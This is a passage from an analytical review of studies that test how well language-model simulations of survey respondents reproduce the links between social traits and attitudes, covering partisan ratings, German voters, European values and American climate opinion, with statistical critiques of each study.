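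These results undermine the broader reading that many people took from the original paper, that language models in general reproduce the associations in survey data. They don't show that the GPT-3 result was wrong. GPT-3's correlation is above the median of the new ones, and its mean absolute difference is smaller than in any of the 53 configurations, though part of that advantage may come from sample size, since Cummins used 500 respondents to save money. None of the 66 configurations used GPT-3 itself, so they don't show how fragile its result was. The finding comes from one model with one kind of prompt at one temperature, and a researcher who switches to a newer model has to test it again. Newer models did no better than older ones in Cummins's comparisons.

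Researchers also cannot assume that the best configuration for one dataset will work well on another. Cummins ran 252 configurations on the two psychological scales described earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with full personal information did best on the election data but ranked only at the 27th percentile for the correlation between the scales. Small changes to a configuration could change that correlation a lot. One GPT-3.5 simulation gave 0.24 at temperature 1, close to the human correlation of 0.26, but the same set-up gave −0.18 at temperature 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

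Good performance on one criterion didn't carry over to others either. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the scales tended to make slightly larger errors in the correlation between those scales.

Cummins also picked the configuration that best fit half of the human data and tested it on the other half. This worked fairly well on the election data, with a correlation of 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. On the two scales, the chosen configuration's correlation differed from the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.38 in the second. The human sample for the scales was probably too small to choose a configuration reliably.

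### ChatGPT and stronger party lines

Exaggerated associations were reported soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with personas based on 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. Each persona had ten traits, including party and ideology. The researchers asked the model 30 times per persona to rate feelings towards groups such as liberals, Muslims and the Republican Party on a scale from 0 to 100.

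The overall averages were close to the human ones, each within one standard deviation. But within the parties, the simulated respondents felt much more strongly than the real ones. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and many of the subgroup averages were off by 10 to 20 points. The simulated answers also varied too little. Together, these errors would badly mislead anyone planning a survey. To detect a rise in partisan hostility since 2012 with 80% power, a researcher would need 129 people based on the human data but only 16 based on the simulated data.

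Bisbee and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how each trait related to each rating, holding the other traits constant. In 48% of cases the simulated coefficient differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. The simulated coefficients for ideology were the closest to the human ones. Those for party had the right sign but were too large, while those for traits such as age, gender and income often bore little relation to the human ones. Whether a study finds exaggeration could therefore depend on which traits it examines.

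The strength of the links also changed during the study. The team ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model between the June and July runs. Two average ratings that were 40 points apart in April were typically about 37 points apart in June and 30 in July.

### The most important problem facing Germany

The American studies had the advantage of fixed answer options and covered a country that dominates English-language text. The German study by Ma and colleagues had neither advantage. It used an open question from the German Longitudinal Election Study about the country's most important problem. The prompts were in German and stated the month, the year and six traits of a real participant: age, gender, preferred party, education, vocational training and whether the person lived in East or West Germany.

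Two people sorted 1,500 of the models' free-text answers by hand into the 16 categories, such as health policy and migration. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort the rest. The classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false labels) of 0.93 out of 1 on answers it had not seen.

They began with three models and the survey wave of November 2019. They dropped Gemma early because 42% of its answers mentioned COVID-19, which was still unknown in Germany at the time. Llama 2's answers were almost exactly as varied as the human sample's, with an entropy of 2.90 compared with 2.93. Mixtral's entropy was 2.56, and it fell sharply among supporters of certain parties. Mixtral's answers therefore depended heavily on party, unlike those of Llama 2, which received the same personas.

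The team tested Llama 2 on ten waves up to December 2021. Its V values were usually within 0.05 of the human ones. They were too low for age and education and always too high for region, while the errors for gender and party varied in direction. The errors in the overall shares were large. In spring 2020, 92% of simulated respondents named health policy, compared with 60% of real ones. By December 2021, 32% of simulated respondents named it, compared with 58% of real ones.

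The most informative result comes from varying how much information the persona contains. The table gives V between each trait and the answer in the November 2019 wave.

| Trait | People | Llama 2, only this trait in the persona | Llama 2, all six traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred party | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Region | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Education | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
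| Vocational training | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

When the prompt includes all six traits, the simulated V for party almost exactly matches the human value. With party alone, it is more than twice the human value, and with region alone, the simulated V for region is seven times the human value. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model gives a trait extra weight when the prompt mentions no others. For example, a persona containing only "lives in East Germany" may lead the model to base its answer on region.

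The near-perfect match for education is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. With roughly 9,000 respondents and 16 categories, chance alone produces a V of about 0.04, so there was hardly any human association to reproduce. Party is a better test, and Llama 2 matched the strength of the human association there. But V doesn't show whether each party's simulated supporters named the same problems as its human supporters, and on this the match was uneven. The answers for supporters of the Greens and the Left were closer to the human ones than those for supporters of the right-wing AfD. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier study by von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz found a similar tilt when GPT-3.5 predicted votes in the 2017 German election.

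### Party preferences inside fourteen models

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, also studied German voters, but looked at the models' internal activity rather than their answers. They used 14 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

They started with statements and each party's published position on them, taken from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that matches German voters with parties. They used these texts to train probes, simple classifiers that identify the party from a model's internal activity. With the probes, they found components of the network that make the model more likely to name a given party. The researchers then gave the model personas with seven traits, including age, income and a position from far left to far right, and measured how strongly each persona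 activated the components for each of six parties. They converted these activations into shares, which gave a kind of internal vote.

The researchers summarised the vote in each social group by its entropy, on a scale from 0, if one party gets every vote, to 1, if all six get equal shares. Among real voters with different political orientations, entropy ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. For one version of Qwen 2.5, it stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 whichever group the persona belonged to. For most of the models, entropy also varied little between groups and was higher than for real voters. If all six parties receive nearly equal shares in every group, the groups can't differ much, so these results indicate a weak association between persona and party.

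Two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 7B, tended to have lower entropy than real voters, which Ball and colleagues interpret as sharper distinctions between personas. But a model that favoured the same party for every persona would also have low entropy in every group, with no association between persona and party. The base version of Qwen 2.5 came closest to the real election result overall, but its entropy within groups did not match that of real voters.

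It is also unclear how well internal activations reflect a model's answers. A model turns its internal scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which can magnify small differences. If two parties have scores of 10 and 8, their shares of the total are 56% and 44%, but their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Ball and colleagues' measure might therefore show little difference between parties even when the model gives every left-wing persona the same vote. Their finding about how these models represent parties is only indirect evidence about simulated surveys.

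### Why the early links were often too weak

Two explanations, temperature and the amount of detail in the persona, have direct support because researchers varied each one while keeping the model the same. Lowering the temperature moved GPT-3's links from too weak to too strong. Llama 2's links with party went from about right to more than twice as strong as they should be when the persona was cut to a single trait. Differences like these between studies could easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

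Temperature and the number of persona traits can't fully explain the exaggeration, because Bisbee and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and personas with ten traits, and the party differences were still too large. Their prompt described the persona with "You are", unlike the interview format used with GPT-3. When they changed this to "I am", the polarisation was less exaggerated, but the average error grew. They point to research showing that people overestimate polarisation when they guess what others think, and a model given "You are a Republican" may similarly describe a typical Republican. The German open-question study is some evidence against this conjecture, because its prompt described the respondent in the third person, yet Llama 2 got the strength of the party link right.

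The choice of questions probably also matters. Many of the GPT-3 comparisons involve demographic facts, and it is hard to guess someone's race or gender from their politics. Bisbee and colleagues asked for feelings about parties and ideological groups, where partisan stereotypes suggest an obvious answer. Neither a single V nor an average over pairs can show whether results differ because of the models or because of the questionnaires. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 review of 25 studies that likewise found that simulations matched some outcomes well but distorted groups on others.

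The remaining explanation lies in the models themselves. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, whereas ChatGPT was also trained to follow instructions and give answers that users like, which may have made its answers more uniform. GPT-3 may instead have used little of the information in the prompt, which would weaken every link, as noise does. A more capable model would use each trait but might give it too much weight, and so exaggerate links that GPT-3 understated.

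This account fits the order in which the findings appeared, but it is speculative. A proper test would give older and newer models the same personas and questions at the same temperature and compare the signed differences in V. Cummins's re-run comes closest, but a correlation across pairs and a mean absolute difference don't indicate whether the newer models' links were too strong or too weak.

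## Social position and attitudes in recent models

Cummins's re-run of the GPT-3 test did not show whether newer models make the links between persona and answer too strong or too weak. Two studies from 2026 used measures that distinguish the two, and both found mostly exaggerated links. One compares small simulated samples with very large human ones, which inflates its figures. The other avoids this problem and shows that the exaggeration depends heavily on which traits the persona contains.

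### Four models and two surveys

Chen and colleagues took ten questions from the General Social Survey, on topics such as happiness, abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks. They took another 16 from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 63 countries about topics such as religion, corruption and immigration. The American personas included age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views, from liberal to conservative. The international ones included age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a city or the countryside.

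The team tested two Claude models from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Sonnet 4.6, and two open Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used one prompt to get a single answer and another to get the probability of every answer option. They set the temperature to 1, so a lower temperature, which favours likelier answers, can't explain the exaggeration.

The table shows the median of the stereotyping index (the model's η² minus the human η²) over the combinations of question and trait.

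| Median stereotyping index | US, single answer | US, probabilities | World, single answer | World, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.09 | many invalid answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.03 | many invalid answers | +0.03 | many invalid answers |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.05 |

In the three cells without a figure, between 40% and 85% of the answers were invalid. All the other medians are positive, but far below the extreme cases. In one extreme case, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. In another, confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models.

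The American medians of the index also rest on only three of the ten questions (happiness, gender roles and confidence in banks), because η² requires numerical answers. The comparison of V covers all ten. The median difference in V was +0.11 for Haiku and +0.15 for Sonnet on the American questions, and +0.16 for Sonnet and +0.17 for Llama 70B on the international ones. For Sonnet, the difference was clearly above zero for 22 of the 40 American combinations and 23 of the 32 international ones, so even at face value, almost half of the American links were not clearly exaggerated.

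### Small samples inflate the medians

V and η² tend to be too high in small samples. This inflates the results for the personas, who number about 100 per question, far more than the results for the human data, which come from 14,704 Americans and 91,774 people worldwide. Chen and colleagues describe many checks in their methods section and appendix, including a correction for testing many combinations, but none for small samples. They ran each persona twice, but Sonnet gave the same answer both times in about 99% of the American cases, so the second run added almost no information.

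Suppose the true V is 0.10 for both people and a model. A sample of 100 simulated respondents would typically give a V of about 0.14 for sex and a yes-or-no question, a difference of +0.04, and about 0.26 for seven political groups and three answers, a difference of +0.16. These differences would appear even though the model had made no error. The reported medians of +0.11 to +0.17 are close to this range, so they are weak evidence of exaggeration. The number of clearly positive differences is probably too high for the same reason.

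The stereotyping index is somewhat more reliable. For unrelated variables, chance adds about 0.01 to η² with two groups and 0.06 with seven. Sonnet's American medians of +0.08 and +0.10 are above those levels, but the other models' medians are not. Chance could inflate η² much more for country. If the roughly 90 personas per international question came from all 63 countries, η² would average about 0.7 even if a model's answers were unrelated to country. Chen and colleagues do not report how many countries each sample covered.

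For confidence in banks, chance would raise the share from 1.5% to about 7%, not to 67%. Chance also can't explain most of the differences between models, because all four answered for the same personas and chance biases their results by about the same amount. On the World Values Survey, the median for Llama 70B was 0.11 higher than for Llama 8B. Sonnet's medians were higher than Haiku's wherever both gave usable answers. These differences fit the idea that weaker models make little use of the persona while more capable ones give its traits too much weight.

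The team could fix the problem with data it already has. Each persona comes from a real respondent, so the team could calculate the human V from the same 100 people's own answers. Both figures would then have a similar bias.

### Wrong patterns as well as wrong strength

Predictions of individual answers don't have this bias. As in the invented survey, a simulation can exaggerate a real difference without lowering its individual accuracy, so a low score means that the model chose the wrong answer for some groups.

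Chen and colleagues compared the language models with several simple predictors built from half of the real respondents. One, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same traits, was right for 58.9% of the American answers. The best language model equalled this, and a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and the language models 17% to 28%.

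This comparison favors the lookup table in one respect, because the table uses human answers to the same question, which a researcher who turns to a simulation often doesn't have. Many of the models' misses were also small. Most of the international questions have ten-point scales, on which the best model was off by 1.83 points on average and the lookup table by 1.74. The lookup table would be a poor simulation, since it gives everyone with the same traits the same answer. But it shows how well the traits can predict an answer, and the models fell well short of that outside the United States.

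The researchers also worked out what a marketing or policy team would have concluded from the simulated data. For each question and trait, they identified the group with the largest share of people at the high end of the scale and measured the gap between that share and the lowest group's.

| | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups, simulated ÷ human (median for Sonnet) | 2.3 | 2.5 |
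| The same, range of medians over all models | 1.3 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 4.7 |
| Wrong group on top (Sonnet) | 50% | 72% |
| Spurious splits (Sonnet) | not reported | 28% |

Haiku and Llama 70B produced spurious splits (simulated gaps of at least 25 points where people barely differ) in up to 41% of the international cases.

If the models had only exaggerated real differences, the top group would have stayed the same. The wrong choices therefore point to a different pattern, which neither V nor η² can detect. Some of these choices reflect arbitrary features of the prompt. Listing the answer options in reverse order changed about 10% of the two Claude models' American answers and 14% to 23% of their international ones.

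Small samples distort these results too. If 100 respondents are split equally among seven groups, each group has only about 14 people. Even if the true share at the high end of the scale is half in every group, the highest and lowest shares in the sample would typically differ by about 35 points by chance, which is enough for a "spurious split". Simulated answers usually vary less within groups, so the effect on them would be smaller, but it would not disappear. A random sample of 100 real people would also often put the wrong group on top, especially where the groups hardly differ. The percentages in the table need to be compared with how often such samples would produce the same errors, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

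The clearest example is a question about whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people. Real people with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on it, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points (confidence interval 60 to 86), a gap too large to be due to sampling error.

### Predicting attitudes from 31 traits

Suchecki and Florès avoided the problem of unequal samples by comparing 14,000 real Europeans with 14,000 simulated ones. They took 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and chose 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate, religion and obedience. In October 2026 they put these questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

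Each persona listed 31 traits: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances (such as age, education, income and health), and their answers to 21 questions about personal values, such as how important it is to them to follow rules or care for nature. The traits did not include party or ideology.

To measure how far the traits determine the answers, Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression that predicts each answer from all 31 traits. They fitted it on four fifths of the respondents, predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until everyone had a prediction. They calculated R² from these predictions. Because the regression was always tested on respondents left out of the fitting, chance patterns do not inflate R².

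| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation that the traits predict (R²) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Total variance, relative to people | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that the traits predict | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The last two rows are in units of the human variance and add up to the total. They separate the two ways an association can become too strong. For Gemini, the differences between personas grew to 3.2 times the human variance, and the disagreement among people with similar traits shrank to about a third. For GPT-5-mini, the differences grew less, to 2.4 times, but the disagreement shrank to less than a fifth.

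R² was higher for both models than for people on all 15 questions, but the differences between personas were not always larger. Only a third of Europeans describe themselves as "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. In absolute terms, the traits therefore predict much less variance in political interest for the models (0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini) than for people (0.21). R² is still about 0.4 for both models, twice the human value, because their answers varied so little overall. R² alone would make this link look exaggerated, even though the gaps between different kinds of people were smaller than in the human data.

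Gemini's answers on whether most people can be trusted are at the other extreme. The traits predict 1.21 units of variance in these answers, seven times the human figure and more than the total variance in people's answers.

Random error in the human answers would not explain the overall gap. After correcting GPT-5-mini for its own noise, Suchecki and Florès calculated that human error alone would close the gap with that model on the median question only if the reliability of people's answers were 0.22, meaning that more than three quarters of the variation was error. Temperature does not explain the gap either, because GPT-5-mini ran at temperature 1 and had a higher R² than Gemini, which ran at 0, a setting that favours exaggeration.

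Repeating the questions does not restore the missing disagreement either. GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times for 1,000 of the personas, and the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the traits do not explain.

### Values count for too much

Suchecki and Florès used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each of the 31 traits contributed to the R². They added the traits to the regression in many different orders and averaged how much each one improved the prediction.

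| Variance predicted by | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Circumstances | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

For GPT-5-mini, nearly all of the excess comes from values. Country and circumstances together, which are closest to what sociologists mean by social position, predict 0.118 units of variance in the model's answers and 0.119 in people's. They account for a larger share of the variance in the model's answers, roughly a fifth compared with an eighth, because its answers vary less in total. The model's gaps between social groups are about the right size on average, but its gaps between countries are too small. Gemini exaggerates both kinds of gap, and its excess for circumstances is nearly as large, in relative terms, as its excess for values.

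The models relied most on values that closely resemble the question. Among people, country is the best predictor of whether someone feels a personal responsibility to reduce climate change. Caring for nature accounts for a quarter of what can be predicted about people's answers, but 54% for Gemini's and 62% for GPT-5-mini's. Many Europeans say that nature matters to them but feel little responsibility for the climate, a combination that was rare among the simulated respondents.

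The order of the prompt may have contributed to this. The values always came last in the persona, just before the question, and the researchers did not test another order. They also wrote all prompts in English, which may have weakened the differences between countries.

GPT-3.5 had also overused a trait close in meaning to the question. It exaggerated the links between party and its ratings, many of which were of parties and ideological groups.

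Suchecki and Florès also tested whether GPT-5-mini depended on the traits that the regression picked out. For 1,000 personas, they removed the three strongest traits for each question. The remaining traits predicted 0.23 of the variance, down from 0.43 with the full persona but still above the 0.19 that all 31 traits predict among people. Some of the remaining traits became more important. In a separate test that removed only the strongest trait, the second strongest took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Llama 2 had behaved similarly in the German study, where party had a much stronger effect when it was the only trait in the persona.

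### Closer to the type than to the person

Each simulated respondent in the European study has a real counterpart, so Suchecki and Florès could correlate the two sets of answers. The average correlation was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A perfect simulation of the population would score lower. If a model drew each answer at random from real people with the same 31 traits, the correlation would be about 0.19, the human R². The low correlations rule out using such respondents as "digital twins" of particular people, but they are not evidence that the simulated population is wrong.

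The regression, fitted only to human data, predicts an expected answer for each set of traits. Real people's answers correlate with this expected answer at 0.44, Gemini's at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, so the simulated respondents are more typical of people with their traits than real people are. The overall averages were off by around half a standard deviation on a typical question. After the researchers corrected for this, Gemini's answer was closer to the expected answer than the real person's was in 57% of cases, and GPT-5-mini's was closer in 62%.

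Suchecki and Florès's results only partly support their conclusion that the models answer roughly as a typical person with these traits would. The traits predict about 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers. If all of this variation followed the human pattern, the correlation with the expected answer would be about √0.70, or 0.84. The actual correlation is 0.59, which implies that only about half of the variation that traits produce in Gemini's answers follows the human pattern. The same calculation gives about 40% for GPT-5-mini. The rest consists of differences between personas that the regression does not find among people.

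Most of the excess association comes from links that people do not have, or have only weakly. On average, the models did not exaggerate the real differences by much. When the answer expected from the human pattern rises by one point, Gemini's answer rises by 1.15 points on average and GPT-5-mini's by 0.91, compared with 0.94 for real people. There are large exceptions, such as 2.0 for Gemini on trust and 0.2 for GPT-5-mini on political interest.

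Shrinking all the simulated differences by the same factor would not fully correct these results, because it would weaken differences that are already about the right size and would not remove the false ones. It would work for a model that only overstated real differences.

Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, so a result this critical is not one that commercial interest would favour.

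### Fifteen questions and five dimensions

Answers to different questions also moved together more than they do among people. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. With eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, it is

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For 15 questions, this ratio equals 225 divided by the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix, including each question's correlation of 1 with itself. The sum ranges from 15, when no two questions are correlated, to 225, when every pair is perfectly correlated, so the ratio ranges from 15 down to 1.

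The ratio was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The typical (root-mean-square) correlation between two questions was about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

The models answered every question in a separate conversation, so these links must come from the persona. A few values seem to shape the answers to many questions. "Understanding different people", for example, was among GPT-5-mini's three strongest predictors for eight of the 15 questions, including those on climate worry, redistribution, trust and immigration. People's answers also depend on many other things, such as their experiences and the politics of their country, which weaken the links between their answers to different questions.

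The links would cause problems for anyone using the simulated data to build a scale or sort people into types. Fifteen questions on eight subjects would seem to measure about five things, so a researcher might drop several questions as redundant.

### When minority opinions disappear

Losing disagreement within groups can strengthen associations, but in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) it probably erased them. Li, Li and Qiu tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two contentious subjects from the 2020 ANES, abortion and the treatment of unauthorised immigrants. Their personas covered the 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occur among the survey's respondents. They used the models' answer probabilities directly, so the temperature setting had no effect.

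The variation ratio measures disagreement as the share of a group that does not choose the group's most common answer. The table shows how many of the 395 groups were almost unanimous, with a ratio below 5%.

| Almost unanimous groups | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly all |
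| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | less uniform than the others |

The human percentages are too high, because the 6,475 respondents are divided into groups that average only about 16 people, and a group with a single respondent is always unanimous. Small samples therefore hide part of the loss here, whereas they exaggerate the error in the benchmark of the two surveys. The two smaller Llama models' results on abortion are thus less reassuring than they look.

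On immigration, the models seem to have given almost everyone the same answer. About 55% of real respondents would let unauthorised immigrants stay and eventually become citizens if they meet certain requirements. All four models matched the human answers 55% of the time, about the rate a simulation would get by always choosing this option. When nearly every group gives the same answer, that answer has almost no association with sex, race, education or religion, so a researcher using the simulated answers would conclude that Americans of all kinds agree on immigration.

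Li and colleagues tested language models for structural consistency, which means that the answers of subgroups add up to those of the whole group. In a real survey, for example, the answers of Catholic women, Protestant women and all other women add up to the answers of women as a whole. On abortion, the models' overall results depended on how many traits the personas included. With no traits in the prompt, or with up to three (sex, race and education), GPT-4 and Llama 405B mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, an option chosen by half of the real respondents. When the personas also stated religion, the most common answer in the whole simulated sample became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which only 23% of real respondents chose.

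Mentioning religion shifted the overall result on abortion, when it should only have redistributed opinions among the groups. This probably happened because GPT-4 and Llama 405B associated most religious labels with opposition to abortion and gave too little weight to the many believers who support it. A simulation can therefore show a plausible link between religion and abortion attitudes and still get the national result badly wrong. The immigration answers were more consistent, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate, since a simulation that gives everyone the same answer is also consistent.

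Li and colleagues suggest that training causes the uniformity. If a model is rewarded for matching a person's opinion, and its only information is that 70% of the person's group holds a particular view, its best strategy is always to give that view. This is mathematically correct but doesn't describe how language models first learn from text. At that stage, the lower the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next, the larger the penalty. In a group that splits 70 to 30, the average penalty is 0.61 for a model that gives the majority view a probability of 70% and 0.93 for one that gives it 95%, so training on text favours accurate probabilities over overconfident ones. The argument applies better to the later stage, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. All four models had gone through this later stage, so the experiment cannot separate the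 effects of the two.

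## Party, ideology and climate attitudes

Climate change is a good test case for simulated surveys because real people divide over it by party and ideology. A simulation that shows a divide has the direction right, so researchers need to compare its size with that of the real divide. In the invented survey, V between party and worry about climate change was 0.40. Among real people, V depends on the country and the question.

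### How divided people are

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,151 people in the UK about their party and their level of climate concern. Their counts give a V of about 0.24 with three of the eight party categories merged. Merging cannot raise V here, so the full table would give a V at least that high.

The team also drew hypothetical citizens' assemblies (panels of residents who debate a policy) from these respondents. Panels with a representative mix of demographic groups and parties matched the respondents' climate concern no better than panels drawn purely at random. Supporters of the same party evidently disagree so much that getting the party mix right does little to make a panel's opinions representative.

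An American sample shows similar disagreement. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports scores on a six-item environmental scale from 1 to 5. The 248 Democrats averaged 4.15 and the 252 Republicans 3.73, a gap of 0.42. The standard deviations were much larger than this gap, at 0.77 for Democrats and 1.06 for Republicans, so party explains about 5% of the variation. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen Republican would score higher than a randomly chosen Democrat about 37% of the time. The scale covers the environment in general, though, and Americans may be more divided over climate change.

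The Democrats in this sample guessed that Republicans averaged 2.16, which implies a divide nearly five times the real one. Republicans' guess about Democrats, 3.96, was only slightly too low. Bisbee and colleagues had suggested that a model told "You are a Republican" may describe Republicans as other people imagine them. If so, it could exaggerate the climate divide by reproducing Democrats' beliefs about Republicans.

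### When nearly everyone believes in global warming

*Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024), an early test, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate respondents to the 2017 and 2021 waves of Climate Change in the American Mind, a national survey by Yale and George Mason universities. According to George Mason University's summary of the study (2024), when the personas had only demographic traits, nearly all of the simulated respondents said that global warming is happening, compared with about 73% of American adults. Such uniform answers leave little room for a link with party, which is the opposite problem from exaggerated association.

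The team then added three traits to the persona: how important the person considers global warming, how often they discuss it with family and friends, and whether they know that scientists agree about it. This brought the simulated shares much closer to the survey's. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, with an accuracy of 53% to 91%. The study's 2023 preprint reports that presidential votes did not pose the same difficulty.

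But the added traits are very close to the answers the model has to predict. Someone who considers global warming extremely important almost certainly believes that it is happening. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether the models link climate attitudes to social position, and a researcher could repeat it only with people who had already answered questions about the climate.

Even the best combination, GPT-4 with both kinds of trait, underestimated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening.

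### Six models and 978 Americans

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, deliberately left climate-related traits out of their personas. They based the personas on 978 respondents from the December 2024 wave of the same survey. Each persona gave the respondent's age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party and region, and whether they were religious.

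Six models answered 20 climate questions for each persona. They were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and four small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 4B). The questions covered beliefs, worry and policies such as regulating carbon dioxide. The models received one question at a time, with the persona repeated before each.

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that the models understate how much Americans' climate opinions vary. On average, the simulated answers had 72% of the human variance, and they varied less than the human answers on 19 of the 20 questions. The true loss of variance is probably larger, because these figures pool the six models and so count differences between models as if they were differences between people. On whether global warming is happening, the pooled variance is 99% of the human variance, but the average within a single model is about 79%.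 Llama 3 answered that it is happening for all 977 personas with data on this question.

Some of the remaining variance comes from invalid answers. The prompt called for a number from 1 to 6 even when a question had only four options, and some answers of 5 or 6 to those questions stayed in the data.

"Compression" oversimplifies the results for ideology. The table shows how much each group's climate concern differs from that of moderates, holding the other regression traits constant.

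| Difference from moderates | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | +0.115 | +0.097 |
| Liberal | +0.091 | +0.061 |
| Conservative | −0.121 | −0.111 |
| Very conservative | −0.177 | −0.254 |

The models understate the gap between liberals and conservatives by about a fifth (0.17 in the simulation, 0.21 among people), but overstate the gap between the very liberal and the very conservative by about a fifth (0.35 in the simulation, 0.29 among people). Very conservative people are the least concerned group, and their simulated counterparts are even less concerned.

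Kim and colleagues say they rescaled each question by its own range, but the variances they report fit a range of 1 to 6 for all the questions. On that scale, the human gap of 0.21 is about one step between answer options, for example from "somewhat worried" to "very worried". This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between people and models.

The averages also obscure errors in opposite directions. Relative to moderates, Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern by 0.075, while GPT-5 underestimated it by 0.027. The difference between conservatives and moderates, 0.121 among human respondents, therefore shrank to about 0.05 with Llama 3 and grew to about 0.15 with GPT-5. This fits the earlier evidence that weaker models make little use of the persona and more capable ones give it too much weight, though two models are limited evidence.

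### Compressed and too predictable at once

Another measure also shows an exaggerated association in the same data. After allowing for differences between questions and between models, the traits in the regression explain 38% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 23% in people's answers.

This is consistent with the finding of compression. In units of the human variance, the traits explain 0.23 among people and at most about 0.26 in the simulation, while the unexplained variance falls from 0.77 to at most about 0.43. The average differences between groups are therefore about as large as in the human data, but respondents within each simulated group disagree far too little. This lowers the total variance and raises R², so either measure alone would describe only part of the problem.

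Kim and colleagues also plotted the average answers of many subgroups and found that the simulated averages lay closer together than the human ones. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulation, because small groups of real people have noisy averages.

The temperature setting may have contributed to the lost disagreement, since all the models except GPT-5 ran at temperature 0. Kim and colleagues saw virtually no effect when they tried other temperatures, but they tested without personas and so did not measure how temperature affects differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) finds that a model can appear to compress or amplify group differences depending partly on whether researchers read its answer probabilities or have it write full answers.

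### A gender gap that points the wrong way

American women are somewhat more concerned about the climate than men. The models reproduced this gap overall, but at about half the size (0.021 compared with 0.043). It was too small in all six models.

Among Black respondents, by contrast, women in the survey were slightly less concerned than men. The models made women more concerned than men among Black, white and Hispanic respondents alike. They therefore got the direction wrong for Black respondents, an error that V might not show.

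The human data in this comparison are limited, however. The survey sample included only 105 Black respondents, and Kim and colleagues, who call the analysis exploratory, tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests. The most striking result, that the models underestimated the concern of very conservative Black men by 0.19, must rest on a handful of people. If Black respondents were as likely to be very conservative as the rest of the sample, only about ten would be, including both men and women.

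On average, the models overestimated Black respondents' concern relative to white respondents' by 0.030, whereas Lee, Peng and colleagues had found underestimation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on the mix of men and women in the sample. Their experiments suggest that the two studies' different personas could also explain the disagreement. The models underestimated Black respondents' concern by 0.076 when race was the persona's only trait, but the error was close to zero when the persona had four to six traits but no ideology. The studies also used different models, which is another possible explanation.

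When gender was the only trait in the persona, the models overestimated women's concern relative to men's. Adding one more trait reversed this.

### The missing V for party and climate

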